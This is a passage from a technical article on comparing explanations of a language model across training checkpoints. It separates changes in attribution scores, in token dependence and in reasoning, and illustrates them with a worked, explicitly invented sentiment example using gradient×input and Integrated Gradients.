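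| The output's dependence on a token changed | The effect of removing or replacing that token at both checkpoints |
| The model's reasoning changed | A stated hypothesis about how the model combines tokens, and tests that could refute it |

The analyst also needs the noise and seed controls to call a change in scores unusual. Dependence can change while the scores stay the same, as the three small models show, so the claims do not build on one another.

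Tan and colleagues suggest that Olmo became more attentive to the task during training, which is a claim about reasoning. They kept a failure only if replacing the wrong token could put the answer back on a correct course, and on four benchmarks only 17 to 41% of the failures passed this and their other filters. Passing is good evidence that the answer went wrong at the chosen token, but it doesn't show whether Olmo's dependence on the instruction changed. They could test that by replacing "no commas" with a harmless instruction at each checkpoint. They conclude that their method is informative for some failures but not for all.

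### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model labels "The film is not good" as negative at two checkpoints, with log-odds of 1.7 at the earlier one and 2.7 at the later one. "The", "film" and "is" contribute 0.7 in total both times. With $n$ and $g$ equal to 1 if "not" and "good" are present, and 0 if they are blank, the log-odds are

$$f_{\text{earlier}} = 0.7 + 2n - g, \qquad f_{\text{later}} = 0.7 + 0.5n - 2g + 3.5ng.$$

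The earlier checkpoint adds up the words. The later one also responds to the combination of "not" and "good". An analyst would see only the scores:

| | The | film | is | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, both explainers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Later, gradient×input | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Later, Integrated Gradients | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

From these scores, the drift is:

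| | Spearman, signs kept | Pearson, signs kept | Spearman, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The claim that the scores changed is true for gradient×input if the analyst keeps the signs. Dhayalkar's procedure gives a drift of zero for the same scores because "good" has the second-largest absolute score both times. Both explainers show some change under at least one measure, so the claim about several explainers also holds in a weak sense. But their results differ, since "good" now supports the negative label according to gradient×input and still counts against it according to Integrated Gradients.

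To test whether the dependence changed, the analyst replaces "good" with "long", which keeps the sentence grammatical. Suppose the model treats "long" like a blank. The replacement raises the log-odds from 1.7 to 2.7 at the earlier checkpoint and lowers them from 2.7 to 1.2 at the later one. The output's dependence on "good" in this sentence has therefore reversed. Gradient×input correctly showed this reversal, but only because this model is linear in each token taken separately.

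The claim about reasoning needs a hypothesis, for example that the model has learned to read "not" together with the adjective. It predicts a pattern across four sentences:

| Sentence | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The film is not good | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| The film is good | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| The film is not long | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| The film is long | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the model only adds up words, "not" should have the same effect before "good" as before "long". At the earlier checkpoint it does, raising the log-odds by 2 each time. At the later checkpoint it raises them by 4 before "good" and by 0.5 before "long", so the model now combines the two words.

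The model may still have memorised "not good" as a phrase rather than learned negation. The analyst can test this with "not bad", "never good" and other combinations that are rare in the training data. If the later checkpoint handles them correctly and the earlier one doesn't, the rule connecting words to labels has probably changed. A claim about the internal steps needs more evidence, since two networks can follow the same rule in different ways. The analyst would have to intervene inside the model at both checkpoints, such as by blocking the attention heads that carry information from "not" to "good" and checking whether the effect of the combination disappears.
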